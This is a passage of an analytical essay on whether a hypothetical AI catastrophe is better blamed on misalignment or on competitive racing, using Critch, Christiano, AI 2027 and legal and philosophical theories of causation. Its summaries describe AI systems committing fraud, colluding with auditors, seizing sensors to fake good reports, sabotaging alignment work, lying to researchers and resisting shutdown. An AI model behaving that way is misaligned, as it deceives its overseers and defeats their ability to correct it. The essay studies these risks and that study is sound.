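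Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people can lead at different times, so the process is also agent-agnostic, meaning it does not much matter who performs which role. Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it on course. In the Production Web, competition favours faster producers and eliminates slower ones, whichever jobs they automate first. He warns against treating the process itself as an agent.

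According to Critch, we could explain the extinction by the combined behaviour of many agents, or by the competitive pressure that gradually excluded people. He thinks these explanations are compatible, as chemical and biological descriptions of a human body are. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, while the second suggests reducing the pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He thinks both kinds of intervention are valuable and arguably necessary.

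### Christiano's reply

Christiano thought the story described an ordinary alignment failure. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders, who want production only because it brings them money they can use for other things. An aligned company could automate everything, trade with the rest of the web and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. It would then use the proceeds for what its shareholders wanted, presumably including their own survival.

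He made the same point in terms of selection. Competition favours companies that produce a lot, but it does not require them to value production for its own sake. If a machine does value production for its own sake, someone who wanted it only as a means to something else has probably handed control to that machine, which is a failure to align one system with its owner.

Christiano also expected that an aligned chief executive, human or machine, would explain the danger to the board as the disaster approached. If oxygen were running out, he expected that it would work as hard to secure oxygen as other machines worked to build factories.

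One possible answer is that caring about people costs too much, but Christiano thought the cost was tiny. If the average owner saves 99 percent and you save only 95 percent, he estimated, your share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If each fortune grows in proportion to its savings rate, the loss is smaller, a little under a third, since 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) is about 0.69. After that much growth, you could easily bear either loss.

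Another commenter extended the argument to governments. A handful of major powers have enough control over their companies to force a slowdown, and they are few enough to bargain with each other. Honest AI advisers would warn them that they were going to die, and governments have acted on far weaker reasons. The commenter thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its own user would remove most of the risk, but also that competition would be the main reason people gave badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

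### Critch's answer

Critch replied that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no matter, when systems can be more or less aligned. He thought it unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays 1. Small imperfections in alignment could likewise add up to a disaster over a long series of decisions.

He then described what an individual board might do. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps it close to what the board wants but slows the company down. The board tells it to act without them more and more often, and insists even when the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. On this account, the boards choose to accept worse alignment because their competitors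 are doing so.

Christiano was not persuaded. He thought a central example of misalignment was a system that keeps its owners happy in the short run while drifting away from what they really want. He argued that if a machine takes your property, won't give it back, and can only be stopped by daily checks that make it useless, it was never aligned. He thought the story was dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems were misaligned, but he accepted that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

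A third participant suggested that Critch and Christiano had different ideas of how hard the check-ins would be. If a small team could do them in a couple of days, a system that needed them would be only slightly misaligned, and dropping them would mainly be a failure caused by competition. If they took a large fraction of the effort of training the system, Christiano's description would fit better. This seems right. The six-month method raised the same question of how much extra work is needed, and Critch never says how long his check-ins take.

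The discussion produced one scenario, from Critch, in which the technology is aligned with the people who control it. Two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group arises within one of them that prefers efficient business to those values, and its machines do what it wants. The shift is too subtle for leaders to act on in time. That culture becomes more productive, and the other copies it to keep up. The people in control gradually stop caring whether humanity survives, and eventually they lose control too. If this is possible, competition could lead to extinction by changing who holds power, even if no system is misaligned at the start.

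Christiano asked why that group would win in the first place, since people who care about human welfare can invest for the future too. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy the group or invest in it. Christiano pointed out that this assumes the group is already ahead. They did not settle the question. Christiano's argument is stronger on the original story, in which each company has an opaque objective that nobody chose, and Critch agreed that "misaligned" was an acceptable word for such companies. But Critch's account of the check-ins explains why boards would accept such systems, which Christiano's argument does not.

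### Christiano's own story

A week after the Production Web appeared, Christiano published a failure story that resembles it closely. AI systems take over factories, investment and defence planning, and the work becomes too complicated for people to evaluate, so they judge the systems by results instead. An AI investment adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can make it look safe from outside.

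People respond by adding cameras, audits and penalties, so that fraud brings no benefit if anyone is likely to discover it later. This works for a long time. Many people are frightened by how little they understand, but no country can stop alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Eventually the machines take control of the sensors and data centres and make them report good news forever, leaving everyone dead or powerless.

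Christiano says every machine in the story is misaligned. Each one looks for plans that people will judge good in hindsight, whether or not those plans give people what they want. He denies that helpful machines produced a bad result by interacting with each other.

But he separates why the machines count as misaligned from how they became misaligned. He calls them misaligned because they do things they can easily tell their operators would not want. He lists better alignment methods, agreements to avoid the outcome, wiser managers and a competent world government as ways this could have been avoided, and says that the story does not single out any of them. Even the firmest proponent of calling these failures alignment failures does not conclude that technical research was the only thing missing. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, found the two stories much alike and thought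 that each needed failures of both alignment and coordination to be plausible.

### How the Production Web differs from the example case

The three claims about a failure of alignment apply differently to each story.

| Case | Unintended goal | Missing method | Unused method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example case | Yes | No | Yes |
| Production Web, with Critch's check-ins | Slight at first, then growing | Not entirely: the check-ins help | Yes: boards drop the check-ins |
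| Production Web, as Christiano reads it | Yes, severely | Probably | Not clear |
| Christiano's own story | Yes, in every machine | Yes, if "adequate" means similarly useful | No |

In the example case, one system escapes and causes the harm, and we know that its goal was unintended. In the Production Web, many companies cause the harm together over years, and it is hard to find a single decision that shows one of their systems was misaligned. Critch asked another critic to point to such a decision. If asked the same about A, an investigator could point to the escape.

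The cases also differ in what people know. A and B's managers understand the danger but decide not to use a specific remedy they have. The boards in the Production Web give up control in small steps, and most people see the danger only when it is too late to act. An agreement between A and B would have to cover one method and six months, while one to stop the Production Web would have to cover nearly every industry and last as long as companies kept competing.

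Competition may also be less robust in the example than in the Production Web. Critch counts a race to the bottom on safety standards as a RAAP, because any company that keeps its standards falls behind. But if B would wait once A did, the race in the example would not be a RAAP.

Christiano could accept the example case as described, because it has the misaligned system that his objection to the Production Web requires. Critch could accept it too, because pressure from a rival led the managers to give up a way of aligning that system.

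## Whether removing either cause would have prevented the harm

Critch and Christiano could both accept the example case, so their dispute gives no reason to prefer one label over the other. Another way to choose would be to imagine removing each cause and see whether the catastrophe still happens. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Under this test, running a red light caused a collision if the cars would have missed each other had the driver stopped.

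Philosophers have a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the basic idea is that "event c caused event e" can be explained by "if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred". The best-known version is David Lewis's, from 1973. Lewis judged such statements by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. To find out whether e depends on c, we take the worlds without c that are otherwise most like ours and check whether e happens there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis treated causation as a chain of such dependence, so c can cause e through intermediate steps even if e does not depend on c directly.

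Lewis later allowed for chance by asking whether the effect would have been much less probable without the cause. Both the race and the difficulty of alignment easily meet this test. In the invented table, removing the race lowers the risk from 30 percent to 3 percent, and making alignment easy lowers it to 2 percent.

These are risks, but an investigator would want to know about one catastrophe that has already happened. Suppose that 30 of 100 races like the one between A and B end in catastrophe, and that removing a cause never produces a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. If the developers had been patient, 3 of the 30 catastrophes would still have happened, and if alignment had been easy, 2 would have. At least 25 therefore required both the race and the difficulty of alignment. In most catastrophes of this kind, both causes pass the but-for test, so the test gives no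 reason to blame one rather than the other.

The test does rule out some causes. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch also describes a "flash war". Two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One country's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In one version the retaliation is automatic. In another, people decide to retaliate because the malfunction misinforms them and they follow their orders. Either a more reliable detector or a less hostile relationship between the countries would have prevented the war. Keeping people in charge of the decision would not have, so the test rules out automatic retaliation as a cause. Critch concludes that a harmful event can be both an accident and the product of a robust process between rivals.

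Removing either cause would also have prevented the harm in Critch's Production Web and Christiano's own story, if Rohin Shah is right that neither story is plausible without failures of both alignment and coordination. Shah guessed that, in choosing which problem to work on, a person's interest in one topic or the other mattered more than any general difference between them, although he leaned towards alignment for technical research. That preference was about where an extra researcher would do the most good, and he did not offer it as a reason to call alignment the real cause.

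### The two endings of AI 2027

The table uses invented numbers. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a more detailed example, with two endings that depend on a single vote. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the race, two months ahead of a Chinese company called DeepCent. OpenBrain relies on a system called Agent-4 for its AI research.

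By October 2027 OpenBrain's safety researchers are suspicious of Agent-4. It does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. The researchers want to shelve it and have an older system, Agent-3, design a more transparent successor. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause might give China the lead. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide.

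In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain revises the document that describes how its systems should behave and does a little retraining. The warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and in 2030 a later system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Well before that, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President not to stop while they are winning.

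In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, and it brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its alignment expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without somebody noticing. The researchers use it to test new training methods, and by January 2028 they have an aligned system, Safer-2.

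The slowdown makes OpenBrain lose its lead, a loss A's managers refused to accept. The scenario also resembles a case in which A waits and B does not, because DeepCent keeps racing, adopts a quick alignment strategy out of wishful thinking, and ends up with a misaligned system. OpenBrain can survive this because the US government makes its American competitors sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. Its aligned system is then strong enough to bargain with DeepCent's. A has no such protection in the example case. If B's system escaped while A was still working on alignment, A's restraint would not prevent the harm.

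The two endings of *AI 2027* reflect its writers' beliefs and are not evidence of what would happen. A note at the branching point explains that the race ending follows what seemed most plausible to them. The second ending came from a search for the most likely way people could stay in control after the same vote, so it was bound to go fairly well. *AI 2027* favors the decision to slow down but does not recommend the rest of that ending as a plan. *AI 202x*, a discussion of the scenario, quotes its caveat that the slowdown ending makes "optimistic" technical assumptions. If every new training method had failed, the vote would probably have made little difference.

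A later scenario produced with the same group, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, changes two main "independent variables": OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario keeps the same dates to avoid changing too many things at once, but it also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. The story unfolds very differently, and the other changes make it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the closer race.

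### If B would have shipped anyway

So far, removing the race has meant that both developers wait. The result changes if only A waits. Suppose there is then a 0.9 probability that B ships an equally unsafe system, and that one unsafe release is as dangerous as two. The risk if A waits is

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 3% = 27.3%

A's restraint lowers the risk by only 2.7 percentage points, while joint restraint lowers it by 27. This is a case of overdetermination, in which a second cause would have produced the harm if the first had been absent. If B were certain to ship, A's restraint would achieve nothing, and A's decision would fail the but-for test even though A's system was the one that escaped. (Whether "someone else would have done it" excuses A is a separate matter.)

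The figure of 2.7 depends heavily on the assumption that one unsafe release is as dangerous as two. This assumption would be reasonable if both systems had the same flaw, so that either both would escape or neither would. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated even if the developers do not coordinate.

But the risks could be independent. Two unaligned systems that each had a 16.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would together produce the 30 percent in the table, and two aligned systems at 1.5 percent each would produce the 3 percent. If A waited and B shipped, the risk would be about 17.6 percent. Allowing for the small chance that B waits too, A's restraint would lower the risk by about 14 points. Even if A's managers were quite sure that B would ship, they could still have a good safety reason to wait.

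A's restraint could also do less good than either figure suggests. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* warns that if only careful developers slow down, the least careful may end up with the most powerful systems. It adds that responsible developers may have more resources and talent, which would make this outcome less likely.

With the original assumption, the choice of counterfactual gives these results:

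| What changes | Risk after the change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A waits, and B decides for itself | 27.3% | 2.7 points |
| A and B both wait | 3% | 27 points |
| Alignment is easy, and the race continues | 2% | 28 points |

All three rows describe the same catastrophe. The first shows what A's board could have achieved alone, the second shows what a government could have achieved by holding both companies to the same rule, and the third shows how much depended on the technical facts. The 2.7 points measure the effect of one company's decision, so they don't prove that "the race" made little difference.

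Lewis's method doesn't determine which row to use. Once we have chosen an event to remove, we keep the rest of the world as similar as possible. If the event is A's release, we leave B as ready to ship as it was. Removing the race is vaguer, because it could mean that B never existed, that the companies made an agreement, or that a regulator required six months of alignment work from both. In the last case, the companies would still be competing. Carlsmith points out that being first is also valuable in the pharmaceutical industry, yet drug companies do not seem to race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market have raised the minimum standard.

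The 27-point reduction may not be harder to achieve than the 2.7-point one, even though it requires two companies to change. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant, where it is sometimes easier to persuade everyone to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group. The same may be true of A and B, since A's managers will resist a delay that lets B win but might readily accept one that applies to both.

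Overdetermination can also make it hard to see what keeps people safe. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a castaway whom either of two boat companies might rescue. Both send a boat, and the castaway boards the first to arrive. In a narrow sense the first company saved the castaway, but the second would have done so too. To estimate the castaway's chances, we would need to know how likely the second company was to send a boat if the first did not.

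The top row of the invented table works in a similar way. When alignment is easy and developers are patient, the risk is 1 percent. Removing patience raises it to 2 percent and removing easy alignment raises it to 3 percent, so neither seems to matter much. Without either, the risk is 30 percent. Someone who studied only the safe case might conclude that patience was nearly worthless, even though it lowers the risk from 30 percent to 3 percent when alignment is hard.

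### Two tests that count A's release as a cause

If A's system kills people, it seems wrong to deny that A's release caused their deaths just because B had a system ready. Philosophers call this preemption, because A's release comes first and B's never happens.

Lewis's idea of a causal chain handles one version of this case. Suppose B cancels its release as soon as A ships. By the time A's system escapes, B is no longer a threat, so the deaths depend on the escape and the escape depends on A's release, which connects A's decision to the deaths. But if B still plans to ship the following week, the deaths do not depend on the escape in the required way, because B's system would have caused similar ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about preemption led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of his theory in 2000. In the revised theory, causation depends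 on whether changing when and how one event happens would change when, how or whether another does.

Two other tests handle preemption in more explicit steps. They are easiest to follow without probabilities, so we assume for now that any unaligned release is certain to cause a catastrophe.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the first, called the NESS test, in the 1980s. The letters stand for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It has three steps:

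1. List the conditions that were actually present.
2. Find a set of them that was enough to produce the harm.
3. Take the suspected cause out of the set. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, it was a cause.

If A and B both release unaligned systems on the same day, neither release is a but-for cause, because the other would have caused a catastrophe anyway. Under the NESS test, A's release was a cause because it and the lack of any means to stop an escaped system were together enough for a catastrophe, and would not have been enough without A's release. The same reasoning makes B's release a cause. If A ships first and B never does, only A's release counts, because B's was not among the conditions actually present. B's intention to ship was present, but the steps that would have led from it to a catastrophe never took place.

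Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who are computer scientists, developed the other test as a definition of "actual causation". The steps below follow Halpern's later revision:

1. Describe the case with variables. Let A be 1 if A releases an unaligned system and 0 if it does not, and use B in the same way. Let C be 1 if there is a catastrophe.
2. Write down how the variables depend on each other. Here B ships only if A does not, so B = 1 − A. C is 1 if either A or B is 1.
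3. Record what happened: A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1.
4. Change the suspected cause, while holding any other variables we like at the values they actually had. If C becomes 0 under some such arrangement, the suspected cause passes, provided that no smaller part of it would have passed alone.

If A had not released its system, B would have released its own, and the catastrophe would still have happened. A's release therefore fails the ordinary but-for test. But B did not actually release its system, so we may hold that fact fixed and suppose that A had not released either. The catastrophe would then not have happened, so A's release was a cause.

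The result is different when the releases are simultaneous. A and B are then both 1, so if we hold B at its actual value, the catastrophe happens whatever A does. Changing both prevents it, so the pair of releases is a cause and each release is part of that cause. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition, we could also hold B at 0, a value it did not have, and A's release would count as a cause by itself.

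The refined tests aren't needed to show that the race and the difficulty of alignment were causes. We can add one variable for the rivalry and another for whether systems are unsafe without the six-month method. Setting either to 0 prevents the catastrophe with nothing else held fixed, because without the rivalry both developers use the method, and if systems are safe without the method, skipping it does no harm. Under the NESS test, both are also necessary members of the same sufficient set. So we can use the refined tests to determine whether A's release or B's was a cause, but they give the race and the technical difficulty equal status, as the but-for test did.

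Halpern and Pearl's definition counts some things as causes that most people would not. Suppose a supplier has one shipment of chips and sends it to company A rather than company B, and that whichever company gets the chips will cause a catastrophe by releasing an unaligned system. Most people would say that the supplier affected which company caused the catastrophe but did not cause it. Yet if we hold fixed that B released nothing and imagine that the supplier had not chosen A, no catastrophe happens, so the definition counts the supplier's choice as a cause. Philosophers call such cases switches. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the problem is one of principle, because the strategy that lets counterfactual accounts handle overdetermination and preemption also gives the wrong answer for switches. They offer an analysis that they say avoids the problem.

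The pressure on A's managers should still count as a cause even if we reject counterfactual tests. *Metaphysics of Causation* lists accounts based on physical processes and mechanisms as one alternative, though it concludes that no account provides a complete reductive analysis of causation. If a cause has to be connected to its effect by a continuous physical process, the escaped system qualifies more clearly than the race does. The system acted on the world, while the race only prevented alignment work that would have prevented the system from becoming dangerous, which philosophers call double prevention. But cutting a car's brake cable is also double prevention, since it disables something that would have stopped the car. We would have to give up too much to accept a theory that denies that cutting the cable caused the crash.

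### Whether anyone could have made alignment easier

This comparison may seem unfair to the technical side. If alignment is hard because of how learning systems work, nobody could have made it easy, whereas A and B could have waited. Carlsmith gives a related reason to look at people's decisions. A technology that is hard to make safe does not have to hurt anyone, because people can choose not to use it. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people not to fly. On this view, we should not blame the harm on the difficulty of alignment, just as we would not blame a plane crash on gravity.

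Under the but-for test, something can be a cause even if nobody could have changed it, as when an earthquake makes a building collapse. But the objection is stronger if we want to know what people should have done differently, since nobody could have followed the advice that alignment should have been easy.

A better reply is that people can develop better and faster methods, so the six months could be shortened even if the basic facts about learning systems are fixed. With the invented figures used earlier, cutting the method to two months was enough to make A's managers use it despite the race. If B's managers did the same, and the shorter method worked as well as the longer one, both companies would run the same 3 percent risk as patient developers. Better research would then reduce the risk by 27 percentage points, as much as joint restraint would, even though alignment would still not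 be easy by default.

A's managers could not have produced the shorter method in the final week, because researchers would have had to start on it long before the release. The managers could still have waited at that point, but they could not have made B wait, and under the original assumptions their own delay would have given a reduction of only 2.7 points. The 27-point reduction required B's cooperation or government power, so A's managers could not have achieved it on their own either.

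Governments might also be unable to arrange a joint delay. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats consider sending inspectors to check that chips are switched off, or fitting chips with tamper-resistant monitors. Their engineers think a fairly strict scheme could work, but neither government trusts the other, and at first they do nothing.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the later *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes a world in which the United States and China do make a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent partly on solving alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would have several companies in several countries scale up slowly, over perhaps a decade, when the alternative might be a single year. The delay is useful largely because researchers use it to solve alignment.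 Likewise, if A and B in the example case both waited six months but spent the time on marketing, their systems would be as dangerous as before.

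## Proximate cause and the choice of one cause among many

Both the race and the difficulty of alignment pass the but-for test, but someone explaining the catastrophe to a newspaper would probably name only one of them. In the same way, people say that a spark caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Philosophers call this causal selection.

Many philosophers thought that singling out one cause among many told us little about causation. John Stuart Mill wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have "philosophically speaking, no right" to give the name to one of them alone. David Lewis said he had nothing to say about such "invidious discrimination". Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote both men and argue that selection is useful. They imagine a student who has just failed a test. She would have avoided the F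 if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten her teacher. Only the first thought will help her with the next test. If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, people who argue about the cause of an AI catastrophe may really be arguing about what is worth changing.

### Nearest event, proximate cause and explanation

"The cause" of a harm sometimes means the event nearest to it in time. In the example case, this is something the escaped system did or, more strictly, a later physical effect such as a power grid failure.

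Lawyers use "proximate cause" in a different sense. *§ 14.02 Actual Cause (or "Factual Cause")* explains that in criminal law, a prosecutor must show that the defendant was both a but-for cause of the harm, though not necessarily the only one, and its proximate cause. The second requirement keeps people from being liable for every remote consequence of what they do. In tort law, which covers claims for compensation, courts usually ask whether the harm was foreseeable, or whether it came from the risk that made the conduct careless. These two tests can give different results. Suppose someone hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The injury was foreseeable, because a child might drop something heavy, but it did not come from the risk that made the conduct careless, which was that the child might shoot someone.

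There is a good case that A's release was a proximate cause in the legal sense, even though it was not the last event before the catastrophe. A skipped a method meant to stop systems from pursuing unintended goals, and a system pursuing such a goal caused the harm.

"The cause" can also mean the best answer to someone's question about why the harm happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a central problem of legal theory is whether this explanatory idea of cause is the same one we need for assigning responsibility. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that the two ideas were closely connected, and that courts rely on distinctions people already make in ordinary life.

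### Voluntary acts and abnormal conditions

Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, sets out Hart and Honoré's account as three requirements. First, a but-for condition counts as a cause only if it is a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition, meaning one that is not part of the usual state of the thing in question. Second, an abnormal condition must also be abnormal from the point of view of the person asking. Third, no later act or event may break the connection to the harm. When an arsonist burns down a house, the arsonist's act is a cause and the oxygen is a mere condition, but oxygen might be the cause of a fire in a laboratory designed to be free of it.

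A's managers knowingly skipped the method, so their decision was voluntary and meets the first requirement. Fear of a rival does not coerce someone as a death threat does, although a manager whose board would fire her for waiting might dispute that her choice was voluntary. The race and the difficulty of alignment are conditions, so each is a cause only if it is abnormal.

Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India shows how people can name different causes for the same event, depending on what they consider normal. A peasant names the drought, because the government's food policy is part of normal life there. An international food agency names the government's failure to build up reserves, because other governments do. Similarly, an engineer who has always worked in a competitive industry might name the system's unintended goal as the cause of an AI catastrophe, while a treaty negotiator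 who compares AI with industries where companies cannot compete by cutting safety might name the race.

Lipton agrees that the interests of the person asking matter, but doubts that abnormality explains how they matter. The drought and the missing reserves would both help explain the famine even if droughts were frequent and no country kept reserves. He also points to normal everyday causes, such as the sunlight that warms a rock. This seems right, so nobody can dismiss the race as a cause merely because companies always compete.

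He suggests instead that something counts as a cause only if it made the outcome more likely. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. Without the speeding, the driver would have reached the junction at another moment and missed the lorry, but we would not call the speeding a cause, because it did not make a collision more likely. The test also gives the natural answer that the chip supplier discussed earlier was not a cause, since its shipment only determined which company would cause the catastrophe. It does not help to choose between the race and the technical difficulty, since both greatly raised the risk.

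### What the speaker can put right

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood had a simpler rule for practical subjects such as medicine, which was that the cause is "the thing that I can put right" (quoted in Kronfeldner 2014, *How norms make causes*). Suppose a car with a loose high-tension cable stops on a hill. The hill contributed, because climbing takes more power than driving on the level, but the driver can fix only the cable, so the cable is the cause. Collingwood concluded that people who control different things will give different causal explanations.

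Under this rule, an engineer who can shorten the alignment method should name the technical problem, and a negotiator who can arrange a joint delay should name the race. A's chief executive, who can do neither in the final week, should name the decision to ship. These answers are compatible because each person is describing what they could have done to prevent the same harm. Collingwood was uneasy about using the word "cause" this way, and in the summary of *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (1938, reprinted 2014) he recommends talking about means and ends instead.

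One objection to Collingwood's rule is that people name causes that nobody can control. The peasant names the drought, although he can't end it. Under the rule, a survivor of the AI catastrophe who had no influence over either company couldn't name any cause, even though she could understand what caused it.

Kronfeldner therefore replaces ability to control with willingness to control. In her view, we leave oxygen out of our explanations of fires because we want to keep it, and we mention children playing with matches because we want them to stop. Her main historical example is cancer. Well into the 1980s, regulators set limits on radiation and chemicals, and industry was the dominant explanation for cancer. Later, researchers found that people differ in how well their cells repair damage, while many pollutants proved too closely tied to the benefits of modern life to remove. Attention shifted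 to individuals who had failed to look after themselves. The pollutants still contributed to cancer, but people had become less willing to do anything about them.

After an AI catastrophe, a government that wanted the economic benefits of fast progress might similarly call the disaster an engineering failure to avoid slowing anyone down. The engineering would have failed, but the choice of that cause would reflect the government's priorities more than how much the race contributed.

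### Departures from norms

Hitchcock and Knobe think people select causes by asking how things would have gone if something abnormal had been more normal. They think people make a single judgment about what is normal, combining what usually happens, what people ought to do, and how a machine is supposed to work.

Their first evidence comes from an experiment by Knobe and a colleague, Fraser. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, and professors are supposed to buy their own but take them too. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant then rated their agreement with one statement, either that Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly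 agree). The average was 5.2 for Smith and 2.8 for the assistant, although each took one pen and the receptionist would have had a pen if either had not taken one.

The participants may have just wanted to blame Smith. To check this, Hitchcock and Knobe ran a study with 3,422 people, 327 of whom were professional philosophers or had doctorates in philosophy. In one of its stories, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is not, but one day both do. Participants rated the red wire 4.9 as a cause and the black wire 2.7, and the philosophers showed the same pattern. Since nobody can seriously blame a wire, the result makes it harder to explain the pen answers by blame alone, though blame may still have contributed.

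Under this account, the cause people name in the example case will depend on what they already consider normal.

| What people take for granted | What stands out as the cause |
|---|---|
| Companies race, and nobody expects them to use the method | The system's unintended goal |
| Companies race, but using the method is standard practice | The decision to skip the method |
| Companies have promised to wait for each other | The broken promise |

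Hitchcock and Knobe defend the habit of singling out abnormal factors as causes on practical grounds. In one example, a journal rejects a paper because its reviewer thinks no page should contain the word "and" more than three times. The author could avoid the word in future, but finding a normal reviewer would make more sense, since most reviewers have no such rule. Correcting what is abnormal is also less likely to disturb parts of a system that depend on each other.

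This defence is weaker when the normal situation is itself dangerous. If every AI company skips alignment work, then skipping it is statistically normal, and the habit of singling out abnormal causes could direct everyone's attention to one badly behaved system even as another company prepares to release the next. People might still think the companies ought to do the work, but then the two kinds of norm conflict, and the account does not specify which will prevail. Hitchcock and Knobe admit that people who follow these criteria perfectly will sometimes miss the best intervention. In this example, where racing is the norm, they might miss the value of a joint delay.

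### The argument from nearness

A simple argument for the misalignment label needs none of these accounts: the escaped system acted last, so its act was the cause, and the system was misaligned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to this kind of focus on the last step, but their objection does not prove that the last step is the wrong one to name.

The last event that a harm depended on is not always the one we call its cause. In a story Hitchcock and Knobe use, an assassin poisons a man's drink, and the man drinks it and dies. He drank after the poisoning, and would have lived if he hadn't, but we would normally say the assassin caused his death.

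The argument is better if the cause is taken to be the last voluntary act or abnormal event. Hart and Honoré's example of a forest fire seems to support this. One man throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken, and as the flames are about to die out, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them. The forest burns down, and Hart and Honoré name the second man's act as the cause. But they make an exception if a man lights a fire knowing from a reliable forecast that a hurricane will arrive within the hour. His act is still a cause of the damage, even though the hurricane came later. Lipton adds that someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York helps to cause its loss, even though the thief acted later. So we need to know whether the escaped system is more like the second man or more like the hurricane.

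### Whether the system's own act breaks the chain

In Lipton's reconstruction, Hart and Honoré have one rule for later human acts and another for later events in general. A later voluntary act breaks the causal connection if the person meant to exploit the situation the earlier act created, unless the earlier act created an opportunity that people are known to exploit often. A later event breaks the connection if the event is abnormal and independent of what came before, or if the combination is an unlikely coincidence, provided that the person who acted first did not foresee it.

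If we treat the system's behaviour as an event, it does not break the causal connection. The behaviour was not independent of A, because A trained the system. A 30 percent risk is too high for the behaviour to count as an unlikely coincidence, and A's managers knew about the risk. The behaviour is therefore closer to the forecast hurricane than to the petrol.

If we treat what the system did as a voluntary act, the answer is less clear. The system exploited the freedom that its release gave it, and if no such system had escaped before, this would not be a common thing for systems to do. Hart and Honoré's rule might then make the system the only cause, but they wrote the rule for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law also recognises harm done by animals, companies and inanimate forces, but this does not mean that all of them can take over a person's responsibility.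 For example, an owner who leaves the gate open for a dangerous dog can't escape responsibility by saying that the dog chose to bite.

Even a responsible human being who acts last may not be the only cause of a harm. Hart and Honoré discuss a defendant who carelessly left a lift shaft open. A boy who knew the lift was not there pretended to be its operator and invited the plaintiff to step in. The defendant was not liable. Lipton accepts that we might not hold the defendant responsible, but he thinks we could still call the open shaft a cause of the injury. A has an even weaker excuse, because A created the AI system and the defendant did not create the boy. So even if an AI system were a full agent with its own aims, A's release of it would still be a cause of what it did.

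Tort law reaches a similar result through the idea of a superseding cause. An intervening act happens after the defendant's conduct and contributes to the harm, and it is a superseding cause if it relieves the defendant of liability. A foreseeable act usually does not, especially if the risk of that act is the reason the defendant's conduct was careless. For example, a hotel's duty to keep intruders out would be meaningless if an intruder's arrival excused the hotel for leaving its back door unlocked. Courts are more willing to treat a deliberate crime as superseding when the defendant had no reason to expect it.

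The six months of work were supposed to prevent an unaligned system from escaping, so A would struggle to call the escape a superseding cause. A would have a better argument if it had applied the method and a saboteur had then secretly changed the system's goal. It is still unsettled how courts would treat an AI system that makes its own plans, but foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, so A's managers need not have predicted exactly what the system would do. Whether A was at fault and owes damages are separate questions.

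The race can still count as a cause even though A's managers freely chose to ship and their choice came between the race and the harm. A race affects the world mainly by giving people reasons to choose as they do, and this choice was a predictable response. Collingwood thought that "causing" someone to act originally meant giving that person a motive for a free and deliberate action. B gave A's managers such a motive, and A gave one to B's managers.

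### How far back to go

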